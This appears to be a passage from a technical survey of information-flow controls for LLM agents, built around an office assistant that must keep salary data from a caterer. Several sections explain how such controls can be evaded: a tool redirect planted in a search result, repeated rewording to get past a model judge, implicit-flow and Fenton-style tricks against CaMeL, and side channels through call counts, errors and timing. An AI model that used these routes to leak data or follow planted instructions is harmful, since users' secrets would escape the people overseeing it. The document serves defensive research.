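The one-bit monitor relies on a correct list of reads and sends. Value-level tracking relies on more parts being correct, and an error in any of them can leak a secret.

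Every tool needs labels on its results. Costa and colleagues wrote tool wrappers to add them, but in their evaluation they labelled fields only one level deep, so a nested record got a single label. They also had to infer some labels. They took an email's permitted readers to be its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. That guess is cautious, but others may not be. If a file search returns lines from the agenda and the salary file in one list, and the wrapper gives the list the agenda's label, the assistant can email salary details to the caterer.

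The same mistake about a search result can happen with the one-bit monitor, but it is less likely to cause a leak. If the assistant has correctly recorded any other secret read in that session, b is already 1 and the mislabelled result can't leave. When each value has its own label, a correct label on one value doesn't stop a mislabelled one from leaving.

The interpreter has to carry labels through every operation. If it drops the label when it converts the wage bill from a number to text, the text is treated as public. A tool that reads stored data also has to declare everything it may read, because FIDES computes the result's label from that declaration. If a report-writing tool reads the salary file without declaring it, FIDES can label the report public.

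Value-level designs don't need to trust the quarantined model. An attacker who controls it completely can make it return a false or malicious answer, but the answer still gets the label of its inputs. Even a mistaken plan cannot send a correctly labelled secret to the wrong person, because the interpreter checks the arguments before each call. However, the planning model must not see the data, or its context must carry the right label.

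The proofs also have limits. Costa and colleagues' theorem treats the model as deterministic, although deployed models usually sample their output. Garby and colleagues observe that the theorem covers a single agent loop whose structure is fixed, though developers can plug in any tools, and that neither FIDES nor CaMeL has a sound guarantee for arbitrary programs that agents write and run. Wang and colleagues list FIDES among the unrefereed preprints in their survey and advise particular caution about conclusions in this area. FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and records events faithfully, so it does not cover code that opens a network connection without using the libraries FORGE instruments.

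### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final reply solve it whatever the data is. One example is "Send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack." The planner stores the emails in a variable and passes the variable to the messaging tool. If the user wants a summary, an isolated model can write it to another variable. Neither the emails nor the summary enters the planner's context.

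"If one of my emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is different, because some inboxes require a calendar entry and others don't. The planner has to learn something about the emails before it can choose. FIDES handles this by revealing as little as possible:

1. The planner reads the emails into a variable.
2. An isolated model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and its answer can only be yes or no.
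3. The planner inspects that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner creates the calendar entry from that variable.

The planner has read one bit of untrusted data, so the last step runs only if the operator's policy allows yes-or-no answers from untrusted sources.

Tasks whose plan depends on the data are common in some kinds of work. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with and without injected instructions in four simulated settings. The plan depended on the data in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as making a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES refuses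 the payment. Costa and colleagues count these refusals as intended behaviour, because the planner could not tell a forged invoice from a real one.

An agent sometimes completes such a task by guessing. In one banking task, the user wants a new password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the untrusted descriptions. The planner saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description, which was the evidence most likely to settle the question. The run broke no policy, and the benchmark scored it as a success.

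Longer tasks make planning without the data harder still. *Twin Agent* gives the example of software engineering, where an agent repeatedly runs code, looks at the results and changes its approach. The planner can't know in advance which error messages will appear, so it needs feedback, and any feedback lets the data influence the plan.

An attacker can influence an agent's decision without hiding any instruction in what it reads. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. For example, an agent comparing caterers must read their menu pages, and invented reviews on a page can sway its choice even if it correctly treats every word as data. The paper requires that a decision depend only on content relevant to the task and not on manipulative additions. Labels can't express that requirement because a genuine price and an invented review on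 the same page have the same origin and so get the same label.

Secret data causes the same problem. In run D, the assistant cannot write the booking until it knows whether the bonus pool is large enough. An isolated model can reduce the spreadsheet to a yes or a no, but when the planner inspects that answer, its context takes on the spreadsheet's label. Only the manager and the accountant may read what the planner writes after that, so FIDES refuses the booking email unless the operator has allowed the caterer to learn that one bit.

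## Paraphrase, summaries and estimates of influence

Value-level tracking requires an agent that keeps secrets away from the planning model. If a single model reads everything, the operator has to rebuild the agent or find an easier way to let run A's lunch email through. A common compromise is to relax the event-order rule by adding a content check. After a secret read, the monitor inspects each outgoing message and blocks it only if it finds something secret in the text.

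In run A the content check finds a day, a number of guests and the caterer's address, and allows the email. In run B the summary might include the sentence "Most of the team earns between 40,000 and 60,000 euros, and the two directors earn well above that." This information comes from `salaries.xlsx`, but the spreadsheet contains no such sentence and possibly neither figure. The event-order rule blocks the summary because the assistant read the spreadsheet earlier, while a content check blocks it only if the check detects the salary information in the new wording.

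The check therefore tests what a text resembles instead of where it came from. It relies on the assumption that any text that depends on a secret also looks like the secret. The check can be wrong in both directions. If the spreadsheet lists 12 directors, a check that searches for the file's values will find "12" in a harmless lunch order. The large-room booking in run D depends on the secret but looks like any other booking, so no check of its wording will stop it.

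### Four checks on one sentence

Suppose a note in `salaries.xlsx` reads "Ana Ruiz earns 62,000 euros and Ben Holt earns 48,000 euros." The assistant could pass this on to the caterer in several ways:

- a copy of the sentence
- a rewording: "Ana is on just over sixty thousand, well ahead of Ben."
- a total: "The two of them cost us 110,000 euros a year."
- the word "Yes", in reply to the caterer's question whether anyone earns more than 60,000 euros

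The table gives the results one would expect from the way each kind of check works. They are not measurements.

| Check | Copy | Rewording | Total | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching against the file | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Pattern detector for amounts in digits | Blocks | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Embedding similarity | Blocks | Probably blocks | Uncertain | Allows |
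| Model as judge, given the file | Blocks | Probably blocks | Probably blocks | Can't tell without the question |

Exact matching searches the outgoing text for strings from a list of known secrets. It works well for passwords and account numbers, which are useless to an outsider unless complete and correct, but badly for a salary, because an outsider learns nearly as much from "just over sixty thousand" as from the exact figure.

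A pattern detector looks for text of a certain form, such as a card number or an amount of money, rather than for items on a list of secrets. It can therefore catch the total even though 110,000 appears nowhere in the file, but it would also block a message confirming that lunch will cost 300 euros. A detector that also looked for names would catch the rewording, but it would stop the assistant from telling the caterer that Ana Ruiz is allergic to nuts.

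An embedding-similarity check uses a model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It blocks a message whose list is too close to the secret's. This can catch a rewording, but the check mostly measures similarity of topic. An email about the staff lunch budget is fairly close to a file about staff pay, while "Yes" is not close to anything in particular. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) say in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that similarity fails on short or restructured messages, because there the distance between two texts has little to do with how much one reveals about the other. The operator also has to choose a similarity threshold for blocking, and lowering it catches more leaks but blocks more harmless messages.

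A second language model can read the secret and the outgoing message and judge whether the message gives anything away. It can recognise rewordings, do simple sums and tell that an allergy has nothing to do with pay. But it can't interpret a reply of "Yes" from the file and the message alone. It would also need the caterer's question, which would let an outsider write part of the model's input.

### What exact matching missed in 200 outputs

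Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared exact matching with human judgment. They ran four test agents on each of five commercial models and attacked them with requests designed to extract private data. Two of the agents kept past records in memory, one answered questions from a store of five documents, and one passed data through tool calls. The researchers then labelled 200 of the outputs by hand.

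For each output, the annotators had the request, the secret content, the agent's reply and the verdict of the exact-match program. They scored the reply 0 if it revealed nothing useful, 1 if it revealed part of the secret in a form useful to an attacker, and 2 if it revealed the core of the secret.

Of the 200 outputs, 100 leaked nothing, 88 leaked the core of the secret, and 12 leaked something useful. The program had found an exact match in all 88 and in none of the others, so it missed 12 of the 100 leaks and raised no false alarms.

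Huang and colleagues conclude that exact matching undercounts leaks because a secret can come out paraphrased or compressed. However, the one example they print from the 12 is an exact copy of part of the text. The document contained the line "Wire transfer approval phrase: HELIOS-TRANSFER-GAMMA", and the agent replied with only the last part, which is the part that matters. The program missed it because it was looking for a longer piece of text, and it would have caught the leak if it had searched for shorter pieces.

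The 12% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often exact matching fails in practice. Many of the attacks asked for exact or verbatim text, which probably produced more copies than requests for summaries would. The annotators could see the program's verdict before giving their own, and the paper does not report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed. Huang and colleagues say the sample is too small to compare agents or models.

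### A judge that reads the protected records

Shim and colleagues built the model-as-judge check into a system called FLOWSEAL. The operator first registers the sensitive records, noting who owns each one and who may receive it. From then on, a program outside the model intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something:

1. If the data's owner has approved the recipient, the message goes out. If the recipient is on a blocklist, it doesn't.
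2. For anyone else, the program collects the marked records that this recipient may not see. If there are none, the message goes out.
3. Otherwise, the program sends the full text of those records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED" and gives no reasons, since reasons could themselves reveal something.

Software marks every registered record at the start and updates the marks as the agent reads, so the judge may compare a message with records that the agent has never opened. The check therefore depends little on the order of events, which helps in run C. When the assistant emails the contents of `notes.txt` in the second session, the judge still has the salary records and may recognise the summary.

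Because the program calls the judge every time, nobody can persuade the agent to skip it. Shim and colleagues state this as a theorem that no run can send an unauthorised recipient anything derived from a protected record unless the judge wrongly answers "SAFE". The theorem guarantees that every doubtful message reaches the judge, but whether anything leaks still depends on how the judge, a language model, reads a single message.

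They tested the judge by replacing it with a fixed answer. In each test, an outsider tried to obtain private facts by presenting the request as joint work on a shared document. They separately measured ordinary usefulness on 105 harmless requests from outsiders, running each request three times.

| What happens to a doubtful message | Private items leaked under attack | Harmless requests fulfilled |
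|---|---|---|
| The judge decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| The program always blocks it | 1.3% | 0% |
| The program always allows it | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Always blocking comes closest to the event-order rule. It fulfilled no requests because every recipient in the test was unknown and the data owners ignored all requests for permission, so an assistant that seldom writes to outsiders would lose much less usefulness. Compared with always allowing, the judge lowers usefulness by 7 percentage points and removes nearly all the leaks. Its lower leak rate than always blocking (0.5% against 1.3%) probably means little, since there is no obvious way for a judge to leak less than a program that blocks every doubtful message.

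Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as the judge's main weakness, because the judge can still miss a sensitive value that the agent has reworded or placed inside a longer sentence. It also blocks some harmless messages that mention a protected record without revealing its contents. It evaluates each message separately, so it does not account for what several messages reveal together.

Retries increase the chance that a disclosure gets past the judge. After blocking a message, FLOWSEAL prompts the agent to rewrite it without the protected data and lets it resubmit. If the agent keeps rewording the same disclosure and the judge has an independent 2% chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An operator can limit the number of attempts, but then some harmless messages that were blocked will never be sent.

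The tests also omit the version of run B in which the caterer's menu page contains a hidden instruction. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study and refer readers to other defences. Isolating the judge from the conversation protects it from persuasion by an outsider, but an attacker who controls the agent also controls the text of the message, which the judge has to read.

The low leak rate is an average over the attacks in the test, so it doesn't limit how often the judge would fail against an attacker who chose the wording to fool it. The one-bit monitor ignores the wording, so it can't fail in this way.

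### Keeping only the influential inputs

Costa and colleagues describe context-level tracking as sound but possibly too conservative. A system can instead estimate which inputs influenced an output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of this approach in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, where an output gets only the labels of the inputs that influenced it.

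Costa and colleagues summarise the method as finding the messages that influenced the model's response, then having the model write the response again from those messages alone. In run A the influential messages would be the lunch request and the agenda, so the model writes the booking again without the salary file in its context, and the new email gets the label "everyone". In run B the model can't summarise pay without the spreadsheet, so the spreadsheet stays among the inputs and its label blocks the email.

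Having the model write the email again without the salary file protects the salaries even if the analysis wrongly concludes that the file had no influence. The new email can't contain them, so the mistake only makes the email worse. If the system instead kept the original email and gave it a more lenient label, the same mistake would leak the salaries.

Writing the email again still does not give noninterference, because the system has read the secret before choosing which messages to keep. With ten messages there are 2¹⁰ possible selections, so the selection could leak up to 10 bits about the secret. For example, the system might keep the agenda's paragraph about the large room only when the bonus pool is high. If the system also accepts the new email only when it is about as good as the original, that decision depends on the secret too. The leak is much smaller than under simple relabelling,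 but the operator still has to decide whether to accept it.

Siddiqui and colleagues tried two ways of finding the influential inputs. One retrieves the most relevant inputs and puts only those in the prompt. The other uses a k-nearest-neighbours language model, which bases its predictions partly on the stored passages closest to the text it is writing. They compared both with a baseline that asks the model to predict the right label. In their agent tests, their method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the more permissive label was wrong, which an operator would need to know before relying on the labels alone. For *Sightline*, the corresponding error rate is 3.9%, the share of episodes with missed flows.

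DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a more recent proposal from Columbia University, measures how strong an influence is rather than only whether it exists, since any input may have had some influence. But a graded measure needs a cut-off, and the strength of an influence is a poor guide to the harm it does. For example, the spreadsheet may have just enough influence to change the assistant's answer from "No" to "Yes", but the caterer still learns that somebody earns more than 60,000 euros.

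### Asking what would have happened without the source

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) combine tests of resemblance with a test of cause. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run, so it can report a leak but not prevent it. They designed it to trace untrusted content to consequential actions, but the same steps can trace a salary file to an email.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph with one node for each tool call. It stores labels alongside anything the agent saves to memory, so a note read in a later session keeps its link to the original file. For each sink call, it then compares the call's arguments with every source that the graph connects to it:

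1. It searches for a unique random marker that it added to the source's text when the agent read it.
2. It looks for shared wording. It takes the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, divides its length by that of the shorter text, and counts 15% or more as a match.
3. It computes embedding similarity on a scale where 1 means the closest match, and normally counts 0.60 or more. For material retrieved from memory the threshold is 0.85.
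4. It repeats the similarity test on passages of a few sentences, because one relevant paragraph gets lost when the comparison covers a whole web page.

Finding the marker in an email is nearly conclusive evidence, but its absence shows very little because a summary would normally omit it. The later comparisons catch more rewordings but also produce more false alarms.

If none of the four finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It copies the agent's history and, in the copy, replaces the source's result with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found." A judge model receives both versions and predicts whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments in the second one. If the judge predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports an influence.

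Unlike the wording checks, this test can catch run D. Without the spreadsheet, the assistant would not know that the bonus pool exceeds 200,000 euros, so it would have no reason to book the large room. The judge should answer no, even though the booking contains nothing from the file.

The test compares the real run with only one alternative, whereas noninterference requires comparing every pair of spreadsheets. Suppose the assistant books the small room unless the pool exceeds 200,000 euros, and this year's pool is 150,000. It books the small room, as it would without the spreadsheet, so the test finds no influence. Yet a caterer who knows the condition learns from the booking that the pool is at most 200,000 euros.

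NeuroTaint can also miss an influence when either of two sources would be enough to produce it, because it replaces one source at a time. Suppose the size of the pool appears in both the spreadsheet and a board memo. If NeuroTaint replaces either one, the other still justifies the large room. Each test finds no influence, although the booking depends entirely on secret data. Cai and colleagues handle a different case, where two sources are needed together, by reporting both.

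Cai and colleagues built a benchmark with 200 scenarios in which source content should reach or influence a sink and 200 in which it should not. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the first kind and raised 16 false alarms on the second. Ten of the misses involved repeated paraphrase or delayed reuse from memory. Most of the false alarms came from outputs that were close to the source in topic or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. The study left out deliberately hidden encodings, so the results show how well NeuroTaint follows ordinary rewording but not how well it detects concealment.

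The judge's answer is a prediction, and the judge assigns its own confidence score to it. Cai and colleagues warn that nobody has calibrated this score as a probability. One could instead rerun the agent without the source, but with a sampled model it would again take a great many runs to tell a small influence from chance.

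## Leaks through the agent's choice of action

The booking in run D contains nothing from `salaries.xlsx`. The caterer still learns about the bonus pool because the assistant sends the email if and only if the pool exceeds 200,000 euros. Computer scientists have studied leaks of this kind in ordinary programs since the 1970s. Their main remedy suits agents that write their plan as a program but helps much less when a model decides one step at a time.

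### Explicit and implicit flow

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, distinguish two ways for information to pass from a variable x to a variable y. In an explicit flow, the operation that moves the information happens whatever the value of x, as when a program copies x into y. In an implicit flow, a statement puts something into y, possibly something unrelated to x, but x decides whether the statement runs. Their example is

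y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

where x is either 0 or 1. No statement copies x. If x is 0, the program sets y to 0. If x is 1, the program skips that step and y stays at 1. In both cases y ends up equal to x.

Run D has the same shape when one writes it as a program, with `ask` again standing for a query to an isolated model:

```
pay  = read_file("salaries.xlsx")
rich = ask("Is the bonus pool above 200,000 euros?", pay)
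if rich:
    send_email("caterer", "The large room on Thursday, please")
```

The address and the message are fixed text in the program, so anyone may read them. The value `rich` takes the spreadsheet's label, so only the manager and the accountant may read it. But `rich` never becomes part of the email.

### Which mechanisms stop run D

A monitor gets run D right if it blocks the booking, and run A right if it lets the lunch order through.

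| Mechanism | What it checks before the email | Run D | Run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-order rule | Whether a secret read came earlier | Blocks | Blocks |
| Context-level tracking | The label of everything the model has read | Blocks | Blocks |
| Value-level tracking of arguments only | The labels of the address and the text | Allows | Allows |
| Value-level tracking with a control-point label | The same labels, and the label of any condition the email depends on | Blocks | Allows |

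On run D, the crude event-order rule is stronger than tracking that follows every argument, because it refuses the email no matter how the salaries might have influenced it. Tracking that looks only at arguments also assumes that a secret can leave only inside a value, which is false in run D.

Costa and colleagues' theorem for FIDES covers only a fixed sequence of calls. They call this weaker guarantee *explicit secrecy* and point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, an information-flow tracker for Android phones, also provide no more than this.

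FIDES still blocks run D's booking email once the planner has inspected the yes-or-no answer, but its confidentiality policy applies only to the arguments of a call. If the caterer's booking service offered a tool called `confirm_large_room` that takes no inputs, the planner could call it after seeing the answer, and the policy would have no arguments to check. FIDES also labels the choice of tool, so an operator could close this gap by checking that label too.

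### A label for the program's control point

The classical remedy is to give a label to the program's current position as well as to its data. This control-point label, which the literature usually calls the program-counter or pc label, records which data decided that the program would reach this point. An interpreter maintains it as follows:

1. At the start, the control-point label allows everyone.
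2. When the program enters a branch or a loop, the interpreter joins the control-point label with the label of the condition.
3. Inside, it joins the control-point label to every value the program sets and every argument the program passes to a tool.
4. When the branch or loop ends, it restores the earlier control-point label.

In run D, the condition is `rich`, so the control-point label inside the branch is {manager, accountant}. The fixed text of the email gets the same label there, so the interpreter blocks the email to the caterer.

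A compiler can apply the idea before the program runs. Denning and Denning's compiler accepts a branch only if information with the condition's label may flow to every variable that the branch sets. *Filament* (2026), a Rust library, makes a similar check. In its calendar example, a program counts the days when Alice and Bob are both free, adding to the counter inside a branch that depends on both calendars. The compiler accepts this if the counter's label is at least as strict as the two calendars' labels combined. If the counter had only the label of Alice's calendar, the compiler would reject the program.

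The fourth step makes this more permissive than labeling the whole context. If the program in run D went on to order lunch for twelve after the branch, the order would go out regardless of the pool's size, so the interpreter can allow it. The program's text shows where the condition's influence ends. But when a model reads the answer about the pool and then picks its next call, any later choice might depend on what it read. The control-point label then has to stay strict for the rest of the session, which makes it the same as the context's label.

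Even when the interpreter has a program to examine, the control-point label makes it refuse some harmless emails. If both branches of a program send the caterer the same words, the caterer learns nothing, but the interpreter refuses the email in either branch. Denning and Denning's compiler likewise rejects "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z" when z may not flow to y, although the inner step can never run. They show that no procedure can decide in general whether some run of a program causes a forbidden flow, because it would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Their compiler therefore checks every flow that the program's text specifies, including flows in steps that can never run.

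### Actions that do not happen

If the bonus pool is at most 200,000 euros, the program in run D sends nothing. A caterer who knows this condition can tell from the missing booking that the pool is no larger than that, and the monitor has no tool call to refuse. The control-point label prevents this leak indirectly, because it makes the monitor refuse the booking when the pool is larger, so the caterer receives nothing in either case.

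This works only if the refusal stays invisible. If the interpreter stops the whole program when it refuses an email, and the lunch order comes after the branch, the order will not be placed whenever the pool exceeds 200,000 euros, and only then. To avoid this, the interpreter would have to skip the refused email and continue.

Skipped steps cause a second problem for monitors that assign labels while a program runs. Garby and colleagues describe it in CaMeL, whose interpreter refuses an email inside a branch on a secret. The trick goes back to J. S. Fenton's work in the 1970s. Adapted to the caterer, it replaces the last two lines of the program above:

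```
large = True
check = True
if rich:
    check = False
if check:
    large = False
if large:
    send_email("caterer", "The large room on Thursday, please")
```

| | Pool above 200,000 euros | Pool of 200,000 euros or less |
|---|---|---|
| `check` after the first branch | False, labelled secret | True, labelled public |
| Second branch | Skipped | Runs, on a public condition |
| `large` at the end | True, labelled public | False, labelled public |
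| Email | Sent | Not sent |

The interpreter raises a variable's label only when the program sets the variable. When the pool is large, the program skips the step that sets `large`, so `large` stays public even though its value depends on the pool. The last condition is therefore labeled public, and the email goes out.

Checking the whole plan before it runs avoids this, because the check covers both branches. *SPA* does this, following both data and control dependencies. It rejects an unsafe plan before any tool has run, so the rejection can't depend on what the salary file contains. It also never tells the planning model why a plan failed or asks for another, which prevents the leak through repeated attempts that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retry loop. The drawback is that one poorly written line in the plan makes a harmless request fail.

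Agents can also leak secrets by refusing to act. Shim and colleagues built an attack in which an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented statements about someone's private life and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent deletes the invented statements but refuses to delete the true ones, so the outsider learns which are true. In tests on an agent with live Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7% of the private items leaked under PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence in which a language model looks for privacy violations, and none leaked under FLOWSEAL. The event-order rule would also stop this attack if the operator counts an edit to a shared page as an external send.

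### CaMeL's strict mode and what remains

CaMeL can apply the control-point label to programs that a model has written. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of leaks through shared hardware, CaMeL's paper analyses three indirect leaks: external requests that depend on a condition, errors that change which visible actions follow, and timing, in an example that uses a clock. In strict mode, the interpreter passes a condition's label to whatever depends on that condition, which addresses the paper's examples of the first two. The interpreter also gives programs no access to a clock, which addresses the timing example. All three kinds of leak can take forms that these measures don't cover.

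**The number of calls.** A program could fetch the caterer's menu page once for every 10,000 euros in the bonus pool. The requests are identical and public, but a caterer who sees 21 of them in the server log can infer that the pool is between 210,000 and 219,999 euros. Strict mode gives each request the label of the loop's condition, but this helps only if the operator treats fetching a page as a way of sending data.

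In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a short proposal from the company SentinelAI, Tallam and Miller (2025) recommend strict mode for every loop whose length depends on a secret. They describe strict mode as stopping calls that change something. Under that description, menu fetches would still go through because they change nothing. They also suggest limiting the number of repetitions and combining repeated calls into one. A limit of 32 fetches still leaves 33 possible counts, whereas a single combined call hides the count. Their claim that CaMeL omits side channels conflicts with *PolicySniff*'s account of the original CaMeL paper.

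**Errors.** Denning and Denning describe a program that repeatedly adds a secret number to a running total and writes the count of additions to a public file. The program stops when the total becomes too large for the machine. If the secret is a salary of 62,000 euros and the largest number the machine can hold is 1,000,000, the last count in the file is 16. Anyone who reads the file and knows the machine's limit can estimate the salary as 1,000,000/16, or 62,500 euros. Denning and Denning propose disabling every automatic stop except those for which the program specifies a response, and checking that response as if it were a branch on the variable that caused the error.

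In an agent, the error may come from an isolated model that can't find what the program asked for. If the program then ends without ordering lunch, the caterer learns that the search failed. Tallam and Miller propose returning failure as an ordinary value, so that the program continues in the same way whether or not the search succeeds.

**Timing.** A program without a clock can't measure a delay and act on it, but the caterer can still note when an email arrives. If the assistant writes the manager a long report only when the pool is large, and then orders lunch, the order arrives later in those years. Denning and Denning place timing outside what their methods cover, as do Costa and colleagues. Tallam and Miller suggest making every run take as long as the slowest one, which is hard to arrange for a language model whose answers vary in length. Sending all outgoing email at a fixed hour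 would hide the delay as long as the work always finishes by then. *PolicySniff* studies an observer who needs no email, and who instead runs programs on the same graphics processor as the model and infers from how those programs behave which set of policies the model is working under.

### How many bits a choice can carry

Some operators may prefer to limit these leaks rather than prevent them. As with a child context's reply, one choice among k actions that the outsider can tell apart carries at most log₂ k bits. A series of n such choices has kⁿ possible outcomes, so it carries at most

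log₂(kⁿ) = n · log₂ k bits.

| What the caterer can observe | Possible outcomes | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Large room, small room or no booking | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Ten choices between two rooms | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Ten choices among large, small and none | 59,049 | 15.8 bits |
| The order in which ten fixed emails arrive | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |

The leak in the last row is easy to overlook because the agent sends all ten emails whatever the secret is, and none of them contains anything confidential. But their order can carry more information than a six-digit number, which needs about 20 bits.

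These are maximums. If the assistant applies the same test to the same pool in ten successive weeks, the ten bookings reveal no more than the first. But an attacker who can set the threshold each time can halve the remaining range with each booking, and so determine any six-digit figure in 20 bookings.

The bound also describes an average, and a single outcome can reveal much more. Suppose the pool is equally likely to be any of 1,000 amounts, and the assistant books the large room only for one particular amount. The booking reveals about 0.01 bits on average, but if the caterer receives a request for the large room, the caterer knows the exact amount.

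Whether this bound is acceptable depends first on the secret. Someone who learns 10 bits of a random 128-bit access key still cannot guess the rest, but one bit is enough to reveal whether Ana is about to be dismissed. The operator also has to fix k and n in software outside the model, count every difference the outsider can see (including the order of actions and the absence of any action), and add up the leakage across all sessions that use the same secret. With one session per working day, a limit of one bit per session allows about 250 bits a year.

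### Secrets that steer actions and outsiders who steer actions

In run D, secret data influences an action that an outsider can see, which is a failure of confidentiality. Untrusted text can also influence an action that only the user should control, which is a failure of integrity. *SPA* takes its confidentiality rule from Bell and LaPadula and its integrity rule from Kenneth Biba's counterpart, which bars less trusted data from influencing actions that require more trusted inputs. Each rule needs its own control-point label because a condition can be secret but trusted, like the size of the bonus pool, or public but untrusted, like a sentence on the caterer's menu page.

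Cai and colleagues describe an example of the second failure, which they call a tool redirect. An agent searches the web and normally passes the results to a tool that runs code. An attacker plants a search result, worded as a compliance notice, saying that all results must first go to an address the attacker controls. The agent then uses a different tool to send its research there. If the research came from public pages, nothing confidential has leaked, and a rule about secret reads would not apply. The harm is that the attacker chose the agent's next action. Run D is the reverse case, because the spreadsheet is trustworthy and an integrity check would not flag the booking.

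The attacker's text need not reappear in the call, so detecting a redirect requires a counterfactual test like NeuroTaint's. In 40 scenarios where untrusted text influenced an action without being copied into it, NeuroTaint detected 37 and FIDES, the baseline Cai and colleagues used, detected 17. The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents redirects, because Cai and colleagues used FIDES to report paths from sources to sinks, not to block calls.

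Counting bits is less useful for integrity. An operator who lets FIDES act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data limits the outsider's influence to one bit. That bit is harmless when it decides whether a meeting goes into the calendar, but not when it decides whether the agent pays an invoice. The operator therefore has to be willing to accept whichever permitted answer an attacker would pick. Garby and colleagues note that Costa and colleagues left the setting that allows such answers switched off in their own evaluation.

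## Releasing secret-derived data the user wants sent

Suppose the company has hired an outside accountant, who needs the payroll total for a tax return but should not learn any individual's salary. Unlike the accountant in the earlier examples, this one is not on the spreadsheet's list of readers. The manager tells the assistant, "Email my accountant the payroll total." The assistant has to read `salaries.xlsx` to work out the total, so the event-order rule blocks the email. The email also violates noninterference, because the total changes when the salaries do.

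Better tracking can't help here, because labels on values and estimates of influence justify sending an email only when it does not depend on the secret, and this email does depend on it. Someone with the authority to release the number has to decide that the accountant may have it.

### Four questions about a release

Security researchers use the term declassification for the deliberate release of data derived from secrets. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, surveys the policies that govern it and sorts them by what the system releases, who releases it, where in the system this happens, and when. One of its examples is a program that publishes the average salary from a secret database.

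**What.** A policy can name the one fact that may leave. For the payroll email, the condition is

if total(s₀) = total(s₁), then Out(p, s₀) = Out(p, s₁), for every p, s₀ and s₁.

Under this condition, the accountant must not be able to tell apart two spreadsheets with the same total. Noninterference is stricter and requires that the accountant be unable to tell any two spreadsheets apart. Because the condition compares the original spreadsheets, it rules out overwriting all forty salaries with Ana's 62,000 euros and then sending the "total" of 2,480,000. The accountant could divide that by forty to get Ana's salary, and a different salary for Ana would have changed the email even if the true total had been the same. But the condition does not stop two correct totals from revealing a salary together. If Ana joins in May and nobody else's pay changes, the difference between April's total and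 May's is her pay.

A release policy also needs to specify who controls the release. Some systems do this by recording an owner in the label of each piece of data and letting only the owner release it. Sabelfeld and Sands show why this is needed with the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If nobody has specified who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number.

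A policy can restrict where secret data is released by routing every release through one component. That component may receive secret data and send data out, but nothing else may pass secret data to an outsider. For the payroll email, the component could be a short program that adds up the pay column.

**When.** A release may have to wait for an event. For example, a seller may release a software key only after receiving payment. A rule about the order of events can express this condition directly.

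### Keeping an attacker out of the decision

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition for systems that somebody may attack. As Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it, a release is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches. They illustrate this with a program that, in simplified notation, reads

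```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here z is secret, and anyone can read y. The program violates noninterference by design. An attacker who can set x decides whether z is released, and one who can have another secret copied into z changes what is released. If the attacker can do neither, the release is robust.

The office assistant can fail in both ways. A hidden instruction on the caterer's menu page might make it email the payroll total when nobody asked for it, or paste the medical notes into a message that the manager did ask for.

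To state the condition exactly, write Out(a, s) for what the attacker sees after taking the actions a when the secret is s. For any two spreadsheets s₀ and s₁ and any two courses of action a and a′, robustness requires that

if Out(a, s₀) = Out(a, s₁), then Out(a′, s₀) = Out(a′, s₁).

Robust declassification requires that if an attacker can't tell two spreadsheets apart by doing one thing, they can't do so by doing something else. According to a University of Oregon summary, checking ordinary correctness takes one run, while noninterference requires comparing two runs and robust declassification four. A monitor that follows a single run therefore can't check robustness exactly, and agent designs enforce a stricter rule. They refuse a release, or require confirmation, whenever untrusted data might have influenced it.

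Robustness does not protect against mistakes. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that it treats any leak as intended unless an attacker can affect it, so an email is robust even if the manager typed the caterer's address by accident.

This rule can also be too strict. Suppose the accountant's new address arrives by email, which anyone could have written. The assistant is not allowed to send the total there, because untrusted data would determine the recipient. Myers and colleagues add an operation called endorsement, which explicitly treats untrusted data as trusted. The manager could endorse the new address after phoning the accountant. Their relaxed guarantee, qualified robustness, does not restrict how the value of endorsed data affects a release, so an attacker who gets the manager to endorse a false address receives the payroll total.

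### An approval between the read and the send

An operator can add an exception to the event-order rule, so that the assistant may not send anything to an outsider after a secret read unless the user approved in between. In the notation used earlier, this is

□(external send → (¬◆ secret read ∨ (¬secret read S approval)))

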